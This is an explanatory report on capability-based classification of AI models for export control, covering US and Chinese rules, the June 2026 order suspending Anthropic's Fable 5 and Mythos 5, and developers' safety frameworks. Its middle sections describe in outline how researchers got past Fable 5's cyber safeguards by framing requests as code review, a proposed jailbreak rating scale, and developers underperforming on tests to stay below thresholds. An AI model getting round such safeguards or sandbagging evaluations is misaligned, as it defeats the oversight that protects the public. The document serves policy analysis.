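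The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the 2025 rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to data centres. The Bureau stated in the new rule that the 2025 rule had "never been enforced", so there is no record of how companies would have counted their operations, how often N would have changed, or whether officials could have caught a false declaration. In June 2026, officials sought to stop exports of particular models by sending Anthropic a letter.

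### China's draft of October 2026

Since 2001, China has published a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Companies need a licence to export restricted technologies. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of which concern AI (商务部, 2026).

The details are in an annex to the announcement. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) gives several of its entries with their codes. Entry 266504X restricts a large model if it meets any one of three conditions:

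1. Its training took at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
3. Its capability is at a "globally leading level", which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

The first condition uses the same number as the American entry. Adding the parameter count makes a real difference, because many large models use only a small part of their parameters for any one piece of text. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

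C = 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters in use at a time and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. Imagine a model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its total is 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of the compute threshold, but it is restricted because of its size. A model with only 400 billion parameters that uses all of them, and trains on 42 trillion tokens, just reaches 10²⁶.

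The third condition can cover a model that falls below both numerical limits. The journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, below the limit, but ranks in the top ten. Its developer has already published the full weights, so 荣 expects no practical restriction on it. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, by contrast, has more than two trillion parameters and is closed. These classifications are 荣's own. The ministry named no models, and Token Runner declined to guess which ones the entry would cover.

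#### Agents

Entry 266505X covers agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps using other software. According to 荣, an agent technology is restricted if it meets any of these descriptions:

- It breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks, with 80% accuracy in dividing up the task and 90% success on the subtasks.
- It coordinates at least 60 agents at once, taking no more than twice as long as a single agent, with 85% consistency.
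- It can use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and succeeding 90% of the time when it has to combine three or more.

The entry also covers systems that make fast decisions in changing conditions. To qualify, a system must either plan at least 20 steps ahead or run at least ten agents, and it must also control at least ten units with a delay of 200 milliseconds or less and beat 90% of humans on a standard game benchmark. 荣 connects this description with military uses, but points out that Chinese companies' programs for StarCraft II and similar games already play better than almost any professional. The games would remain free to export, but officials would review the decision engines behind them.

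These come closer than anything else on either country's list to describing capability directly. They resemble a machine tool's precision in form, but the percentage of tasks completed depends much more on which tasks are chosen than a measurement in micrometres depends on which instrument is used. An agent might pick the right tool 95% of the time from a clearly labelled catalogue and 70% of the time from a badly labelled one. The score also depends on elicitation, so a developer who wants to stay below 90% can put less effort into getting the model to perform well on the test.

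The counts are also easy to change after delivery. If an agent comes with 150 tools, the buyer may be able to connect another 50 in an afternoon.

#### Data, customers and functions

The draft prohibits exports of large models that developers train on China's "core data" and then offer as a service, and restricts those trained on "important data". Both are categories in China's data security laws, and core data is the more sensitive. This kind of classification depends on the training data, so a developer with good records knows it before training begins, and it does not change as the model ages. An outsider would struggle to determine it from the finished model unless the model repeated something recognisable.

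The draft also prohibits some agents because of where people use them. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, describes these as agents that serve key information infrastructure, national defence and core government affairs. According to 荣, the prohibition applies only if such use is the agent's special or main purpose and the agent reaches the performance levels of entry 266505X. An agent that schedules repairs for a supermarket chain would then be restricted, but it might be prohibited if it were adapted mainly for running a power grid.

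Other AI entries are defined by function. In answers to reporters, 商务部 (2026) gave two examples: technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, which would be prohibited, and technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI, which would be restricted. The drafters of the intrusion software entry also had trouble with vulnerability research, because defenders do it too. A good general-purpose coding model can find vulnerabilities whether or not its developer meant it to, so a broad reading of the restriction would cover most leading models, while a reading limited to dedicated tools would exclude them all.

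#### What counts as an export

The controls can apply to a model or not, depending on how the company supplies it. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, they apply when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Companies may offer restricted models to foreigners through APIs, apps, websites and online software, or in lightweight versions that run on the customer's device, without this counting as an export of the model technology. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count as an export, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud can get an automatic licence.

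China and the United States thus both excluded services, and neither list entry would specify what a model may do for a foreign customer over the internet. However, the ministry worded its exclusion for restricted models, so it does not clearly extend to prohibited ones, such as those trained on core data.

The Chinese controls do not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, just as 4E091 did not cover published weights. But a company would need a licence to publish a restricted model for the first time, which the ministry promises to issue automatically, more or less on filing. A Chinese developer would therefore have to classify its model before publishing it, which an American developer under 4E091 would not have had to do. Officials would learn of the release beforehand, and could presumably stop issuing licences automatically if a model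 worried them.

#### Registration before the list is final

The public had until 15 November to comment on the draft, including its technical thresholds. Token Runner found no final catalogue on 28 October, and none seems to have appeared by early December. With immediate effect, and until the final catalogue is in force, exporters must register before exporting any technology in the annex, including exports they have begun but not finished.

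The draft from China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部) would require registration when a technology is sold to a foreign party, when it is licensed for use abroad, or when its owner or controller changes to a foreign party. The ministry could also require registration in other cases by notifying the company, much as BIS can with an "is informed" letter. Rong (荣) connects the draft with Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026. A control that applied only to software shipments would not have covered the deal, because Meta was buying the company itself.

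Exporters must first compare their technology with the annex, so they classify it themselves, under a draft whose thresholds may still change. They then report the technology's sender, recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. On 23 October MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models. The registration is not a licence and does not indicate that officials checked the company's classification.

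### Declaring a rank

The entries on the two countries' lists, together with the 2018 proposal, rely on very different facts, which developers learn at different times.

| Entry or proposal | What decides the class | When the developer can know |
|---|---|---|
| US notice, 2018 | Field of research | At the start of the project |
| 0D521, 2020 | Function and method | At the design stage |
| 4E091, 2025 | Training compute, publication of the weights, and the best open model | Compute before training, the comparison with open models only at export |
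| China, large models | Compute, parameter count or world rank | Compute and parameters before training, rank only at export |
| China, agents | Measured performance | After testing |
| China, core-data and important-data models | Training data | Before training |
| China, agents for sensitive sectors | Customer or sector, plus measured performance | After testing, once the main use is known |
| China, malicious code and vulnerability discovery | Function | At the design stage for a dedicated tool, after testing for a general-purpose model |

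World rank is the hardest of these to declare in advance, because it depends on other companies' products. Suppose a developer's closed model is below both size limits but ranks eighth in the world in March, when the developer licenses the weights to a firm in Jakarta. That export is restricted. By June, competitors have released four better models, so the developer's model ranks twelfth. The rank condition would no longer restrict licensing the same weights to a second firm in Jakarta, even though an inspector would find no difference between the two copies.

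A model is even harder to rank before release, because it has no public score and the developer can only estimate how it will do and which rivals will appear in the meantime. Rankings also vary between evaluations, so a model may be sixth at coding and fifteenth at general questions. It is also unclear what counts as one model. If each company's large, medium and fast versions count separately, three or four companies could fill the top ten.

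A limit based on rank has an advantage over one based on a number of operations because it doesn't go out of date. The limits on computers went out of date almost as fast as officials could raise them, but there will always be ten models in the top ten. Ranking therefore suits a government that wants to keep its best technology at home, and Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times said one purpose of the catalogue was to prevent the outflow of core technologies. Ranking is much less useful for preventing misuse, because a model that can break into a hospital's network can still do so after ten better ones appear. If progress stopped, the class would also still contain ten models, however harmless they were.

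China's Ministry of Commerce told reporters that the entries would give companies clear boundaries for compliance. For compute and parameter counts, they mostly do. But a company whose model might rank ninth or eleventh can't tell whether it will fall in the restricted top ten, so the safest course is to treat it as restricted from the start. If many companies do that, officials will receive declarations for a good number of models outside the top ten, and a declaration will be poor evidence that a model is in that group.

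## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model released as two products

Entry 4E091 let developers offer a listed model to foreigners over the internet, as China's later draft also does. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted such use for the first time, for two products that the AI company Anthropic had built on a single model. The restrictions lasted 18 days and are the fullest test so far of sorting a general-purpose model already in use into a capability class.

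### One model, two scopes

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic described them as the same underlying model, and they cost the same. Models of this class are very good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic had given the first one, Claude Mythos Preview, only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Those members could now move to Mythos 5, which answers cybersecurity requests that Fable 5 does not.

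The set of tasks the model can do, K, was therefore nearly the same for both products, but Anthropic gave each a different scope, S. To keep Fable 5 within its scope, the company trained it to decline dangerous requests and added safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and outputs. Fable 5 still has the cyber capabilities, but Anthropic blocks requests for them, so the title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is misleading.

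The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it and the user gets a notice. More than 95% of early sessions had no flagged requests, and in those sessions Anthropic considered Fable 5's performance effectively the same as Mythos 5's.

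Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow selection of questions about bioweapons, but for Fable 5 it diverted most requests related to biology or chemistry to a weaker model. One reason was a test in which Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The company was not yet confident that it could separate dangerous biology requests from harmless ones, so it classed requests by subject and accepted that many harmless ones would be diverted.

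Anthropic can switch the cyber and biology safeguards off separately, so it can turn one model into at least four products. It planned a third product for biomedical researchers, with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on. In its launch post, Anthropic calls this version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another. A buyer would learn more from a list of the active safeguards than from the name.

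### Benign, ambiguous and harmful requests

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the cyber classifiers are meant to sort requests into clearly harmful, ambiguous and benign. A request to build a chain of software exploits is clearly harmful, while a request to find vulnerabilities is ambiguous because it plainly concerns security but could be for defence. The classifiers block harmful and ambiguous requests, as well as probably benign requests that are close to ambiguous. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin.

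A simplified version shows why anyone would block harmless work on purpose. Suppose a classifier gives each request x a score s(x) between 0 and 1 for how harmful it looks, and blocks the request if

s(x) ≥ t,

where t is a threshold that the developer chooses. Lowering t widens the margin. Take 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. With t at 0.5, the classifier might stop 90 of the harmful requests and 400 others. With t at 0.1, it might stop 99 harmful requests and 5,000 others. These figures are invented, but the trade is typical: nine more harmful requests blocked, at the price of 4,600 more harmless ones. The price is lower if a weaker model answers the blocked requests, since most users then get a somewhat worse answer instead of none.

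Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and it told Fortune (2026) that some benign requests would probably be blocked at first. It reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure counts both correct and mistaken blocks, so it is not an error rate. It is also an average over all users, and a security engineer would presumably trigger the classifiers far more often than a novelist.

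The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's safeguards. A minor jailbreak gets the user only into the margin, or sometimes into the ambiguous group. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Anthropic had said beforehand that complete resistance was probably impossible. The company also began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests that might each look harmless.

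The boundary between benign and ambiguous requests is hard to draw because ordinary programming involves both. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, pointed out that a model can't write secure code unless it can find the flaws in its own work. He understood from Fable 5's documentation that Anthropic would let the model look for individual flaws. Two weeks later, Anthropic listed finding vulnerabilities as an example of what the classifiers block, but said it did not expect them to block all routine defensive work. If a well-informed specialist and the developer describe the boundary this differently, a customer has little chance of declaring correctly which side a task is on.

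### The order and the shutdown

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and runs Anthropic's models in its own data centres. Around the time of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The statement mentions only the identification of flaws. Anthropic disclosed the exploit code later, in its post of 30 June.

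At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence to let any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

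On 26 June, Lutnick sent another letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. The requirement for Fable 5 stayed in place until 30 June, when the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

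| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The public | Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic |
| 26 to 30 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Organisations on the government's list, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion |

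Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5. It writes exploits on request, while Fable 5 is built to refuse. The order makes more sense if officials were ranking the products by who could use them rather than by what they would do for a user. Officials knew who had Mythos 5, whereas anyone with an account could try to get past Fable 5's filters.

Fable 5's return came with conditions. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed to look for security flaws itself, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use.

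### What the government and the company each claimed

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest early version of the government's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents alongside Anthropic's account. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks thought the jailbreak was serious enough to enable the "operability of a cyber weapon", and he presented the order as a last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

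Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, and insisted that the decision was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, did the evaluation. The State, Defense and Energy Departments did not review the letter, and Kessler told the committee that the law did not require them to.

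The case for the government's action goes beyond these statements. Anthropic had warned that models of this class could make serious cyberattacks easier and cheaper, and had kept the previous one from the public for that reason. The safeguards were the main barrier between hundreds of millions of users and those abilities, and somebody had bypassed part of them within days. An official who could not tell how much further the same method might go had some reason to stop access first and investigate afterwards.

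Anthropic replied on 12 June that the method had not led to anything dangerous. It wrote that the flaws were simple and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It later published a comparison, reporting that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. Anthropic also reported that researchers at CAISI, which both sides cited, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

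The two sides also disagreed about basic facts. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), citing public reporting, describes the concern as access to the model's unrestricted abilities, such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. Anthropic instead describes known flaws and a single demonstration. Its statement of 12 June mentions only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, and no request to withdraw the model.

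Anthropic has the better evidence on the narrow question of what Amazon's researchers obtained, because anyone with access to the report can repeat the comparison. Stamos, who organised an open letter asking for the order to be withdrawn, agreed that Amazon had not shown what Mythos 5 does best, which is searching a very large body of code for hours and then writing complete chains of exploits.

But if even Haiku 4.5 could do the task, it was too easy to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, and success at it doesn't show whether the same technique would have worked on harder requests. Anthropic measured the harm in the answers that Amazon obtained, while the government was apparently worried about what else the bypass might get the model to answer. Settling that would have taken further tests on difficult tasks. Anthropic's report that no such jailbreak had turned up by 30 June is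 some evidence in its favour, though testers had been without the public version for most of that time.

Some observers suspected a political motive. The government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, publicly celebrated the order. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose the same controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. That suspicion weakened somewhat by the end of the month. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. However, this was a request made before the model's general release, whereas Anthropic received an order after its own release.

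Stamos's other complaint, which does not depend on anyone's motives, is that Anthropic had no written standard to meet. By contrast, when aviation regulators ground a Boeing aircraft, the company knows which rule is at issue and what it must do to fly again. The executive order of 2 June, ten days before the letter, had set up only a voluntary arrangement in which developers could show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee in July that companies now knew BIS had tools to use if they did not take part.

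### The new classifier and a scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and it blocks that specific technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for these, so outsiders cannot work out how many harmless requests it blocks for each harmful one.

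Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which identified the same vulnerabilities and produced the same demonstration in Anthropic's own tests. For this task, the new classifier therefore changes which model answers and perhaps little else. The 99% figure measures how reliably Anthropic can block a type of request once someone has identified it. That may have been what officials wanted to see, but it doesn't estimate how many attacks are prevented.

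The company also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It has four criteria:

1. Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
2. Breadth, or how many different offensive tasks the same technique unlocks.
3. Ease of weaponization, or how little skilled effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
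4. Discoverability, or how easily someone can obtain the technique.

The June proposal leaves open how to combine the four scores, and Amazon's finding shows why this matters. On Anthropic's account the capability gain was about zero. The breadth was small. But a technique that amounts to asking for code review may be easy to use and easy to think of. Suppose an assessor gives it 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7 on scales from 0 to 1. The average is

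(0 + 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.45,

which looks moderately serious, while the product of the four is 0. Multiplying seems closer to what Anthropic means, because a jailbreak that adds nothing to what people can already do is harmless however easy it is. It would also make the whole rating hang on the first criterion, the one on which the company and the government disagreed.

Capability gain is a comparison with other models, so it changes as they do. A jailbreak that deserves a high score in June may deserve a low one by December if a free model has caught up. Entry 4E091 worked the same way, since a better open model could take a closed one off the list. A changing score suits a company deciding which problem to fix first, but a government that wrote it into a licence condition would have to retest the rival models every few months.

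### Was it an export?

Lawyers argued about the grounds Lutnick gave and whether anything had been exported, but nobody doubted that Commerce can require a licence by letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls that power familiar but the breadth of this use unprecedented.

Bloomberg made the letter public on 16 June. Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that this provision poorly fits an order against all foreign persons. The order put a Canadian nurse in the same class as a Chinese intelligence officer, and the letter did not identify any military-intelligence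 use. Mayer Brown's lawyers were more sympathetic to the claim of risk, given the models' reported abilities, but knew of no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

The second provision, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, authorises interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. It is not tied to a list of hostile countries, so it suits a worldwide order better. Commerce still had to show that using a model over the internet counts as exporting technology.

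Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling. One is the model's weights, which fit export law most easily. But the weights stay on the provider's servers when a customer sends a request, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. The company might need some of those employees to fix the problem at issue.

Another possibility is that access itself was the export. For people inside the United States, Commerce would have to rely on the deemed-export rule, which covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal something of the technology and theoretical or potential access is not enough. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or code. The rule does not even cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although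 a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. According to Mayer Brown, the BIS opinions that put cloud computing outside the export rules were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed the letter.

The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which a foreign laboratory questions a model on a huge scale and trains its own model on the replies. The laboratory obtains some of the technology without seeing the weights. Anthropic has complained about foreign laboratories doing this. The essay in the Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, which is also laborious and has not made object code a controlled release. Distillation also takes enormous numbers of requests, so it could justify a limit on volume or checks on heavy users, but hardly a ban on someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet.

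The same essay suggests that Anthropic might have escaped the order altogether, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated. This is hard to reconcile with the argument about release, because if users never receive the model, the public release probably did not disseminate it. A lawyer can argue the two points as alternatives, but a court would be unlikely to accept both.

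The 2018 Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and a model's output could be such information. If Fable 5 explained to a customer abroad how to build a controlled hacking system, Anthropic would have released the explanation. But the regulations use the word "required", which is narrower than "necessary", and the letter named the two models but no controlled item that their outputs would help to make.

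Under an output theory, the restriction would also have been much smaller. Many of the answers that worried officials would presumably fall under the intrusion-software entries, if any. Licence exception ACE would then have exempted many of them from licensing, depending on the customer. To apply these rules, Anthropic would have had to classify every answer as the model wrote it and know a good deal about the person asking. Its safety classifiers attempt more or less this, but with a margin for error that export law does not allow.

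Commerce had no list entry it could use. It had promised not to enforce 4E091, which in any case covered weights but not access. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use its temporary 0Y521 series of codes to publish the technical features that concern it. Every developer could then compare its model with the entry.

### The lawsuit and the bill

A court might have settled some of this. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with a platform built on Fable 5 and employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, DC. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked the judge to vacate the order. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act. It also cited the statutory protection for "informational materials", which limits the President's emergency economic powers.

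Legion dropped the case after the models became available again. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers, who thought every business that builds on American AI still faced the same threat of disruption. No judge ruled on whether remote access is an export, so Commerce kept a power that no court had tested.

Congress had taken up the question before the order. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the *Remote Access Security Act* by 369 votes to 22 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access alongside exports, re-exports and transfers. It defines remote access as a foreign person's access to a controlled item through a network connection, from somewhere other than the item's physical location. Members were mainly thinking of rented chips, but if a model counts as a controlled item, the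 definition seems to cover a foreign person in Toronto who uses Fable 5 on a server in Virginia.

Senators McCormick and Wyden introduced a narrower version in the Senate in December 2025, which would extend the controls to access through cloud infrastructure. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the bill's definition of such infrastructure is too restrictive even for the chip problem. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the bill as still moving through Congress on 30 July. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

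Critics of the June order inferred from the bill that BIS lacked the power it would grant, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power that BIS already had. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt. The data-centre rule of November 2026 is perhaps better evidence of how officials see their own powers, because in it BIS controlled the chips rather than simply declaring that renting a computer is an export.

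### Model, access, user or output

Several different classifications were in use at once during those weeks, and they did not sort the same kind of thing.

| Who was sorting | What they sorted | What they had to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when naming the products | A model together with its safeguards | Which classifiers were switched on |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Each request and answer | Whether it looked harmful |
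| Anthropic, for Project Glasswing | Organisations | Who they were and what they defended |
| Commerce, 12 June | Two named models and all their users | Each user's nationality or immigration status |
| Commerce, 26 June | Named organisations and certain employees | Whether a name was on the list |

The order of 12 June formally classified the model. It named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but gave no technical feature that would let another developer tell whether its own model belonged with them. It restricted access according to who the user was. The evidence behind the order concerned a few outputs from one way of asking for code review. The class grew with each step from those outputs to the whole model, so the order also took away a tool for analysing financial documents.

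Nationality is a well-defined legal class, but Anthropic could not check it when someone used the model. The list of 26 June was much easier to apply because officials had already done the classifying. But such a list can work only for a product with a limited number of customers, not for Fable 5, which has hundreds of millions of users.

In this episode, the first row of the table comes closest to a declarable class. Before release, Anthropic could state which classifiers were active and how often they blocked a given set of test requests, and CAISI could repeat the tests. After the order, Anthropic promised government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, so it evidently expects officials to judge the two together. It also applied its 30-day retention rule to future models of similar or greater capability.

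A declaration of that kind describes a service that Anthropic runs, and it is accurate only while the configuration stays the same. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cyber classifier within three weeks of launch, so the original test results would already be out of date. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without the classifiers, whichever name it had been sold under.

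## Capability categories in developers' safety frameworks and EU law

Developers' own policies set out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them, whereas the June order against Anthropic only named two models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. The EU's code of practice adds its own list. Together, these are the closest anyone has come to a working classification of general-purpose models by capability, though they cover only a handful of dangers.

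### Four lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories", each with a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels" for severe harm and, since April 2026, lower "tracked" levels in some areas. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) names four systemic risks. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models.

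| Danger | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Two thresholds | Listed | Named |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | No threshold | Listed | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | No threshold | Listed | Named |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Threshold | Listed | A source of risk, not a named risk |
| Models escaping human control | Under research | Threshold | Tracked level | Named, as loss of control |
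| Manipulation of people | Dropped in 2025 | No threshold | Listed as exploratory | Named |

Only the first row has full agreement. Even there, the developers define the danger by what a model adds to a person's abilities, which requires a baseline. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it meaningfully helps a "novice" make a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps a model in its class when rivals catch up, unlike the American entry 4E091 or a place in China's top ten.

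The safeguards are less fixed. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

Anthropic's column has no cyber threshold, which is surprising because the company's biggest release decision of the year was to withhold Mythos Preview over its cyber abilities. Anthropic explains that its policy is only one part of its approach to safety and that other documents cover other risks. The policy's four thresholds are therefore not a complete list of the capabilities Anthropic considers dangerous.

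### What developers have added and dropped

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. The company removed that category in April 2025 because it had limited the framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI judged that persuasion did not fit this definition and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. It kept rules against political manipulation in its other policies. In September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation to its framework, while calling the research behind it nascent. The decisions differed because the two companies had set different boundaries for severe harm, not because models' persuasiveness had changed.

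An export official reading OpenAI's list would need to know that a danger can also be left off because the company can't measure it. A tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Nuclear weapons are a severe risk, but OpenAI moved them to its "Research Categories", partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

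Anthropic has changed its framework the most. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy tied levels of capability to required safeguards, and that the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. At first, an "AI Safety Level" described both models and safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic limited the term to safeguards, so that it could match protections to particular abilities instead of sorting whole models. In March 2025 it stopped preparing each next level in advance because, it said, capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". Anthropic had tried harder than any other company to sort models into numbered levels, so its conclusion weakens the case for ranking them from one to five.

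In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, replacing lists of future controls with a requirement for "strong arguments" that a model is safe. Anthropic found the lists too rigid, but it concedes that different parties may have very different ideas of a good argument. The new approach is therefore easier to adapt to new models but harder for outsiders to check.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard the wording can be. One version is met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold (3 × 3), and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold (9²). Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity. In July it revised the threshold again to specify that it would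 not be crossed if AI sped up research while other factors slowed it by as much. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Some thresholds depend on how a model is used as well as on what it can do. Anthropic heads the column "capability or usage", and its threshold for misaligned systems applies to models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The same weights could therefore meet this threshold in a government ministry but not in a bookshop. One of Google's levels is for a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", so it is impossible to tell whether a model meets it before the model is used.

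### Dangers that no list names

Anything a control list does not describe falls into the residual class. The developers do something similar. Google considers the risk from a model acceptable if it reaches none of the framework's capability levels, because such a model should lack the abilities needed for the scenarios Google lists. Google also keeps looking for other areas of severe risk and promises to review the framework at least once a year. OpenAI reviews its categories periodically and can promote a research category to a tracked one. Anthropic must state in its regular risk reports how it decided which threats to assess.

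The EU code goes further, because its four named risks are a minimum. A signatory must also use what it knows about its own model and similar ones to look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and then assess any that could be systemic. This requirement has some of the breadth of the general purpose criterion in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids a purpose even when it involves a chemical nobody has thought of yet. The code is narrower because a company can only assess risks that somebody has already thought of.

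### How a model gets its class

OpenAI first runs automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and either decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks for a "deep dive", such as laboratory trials or work by outside experts. The group uses the scores as evidence and makes a holistic judgement. Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level to catch models that might reach that level before the next full assessment.

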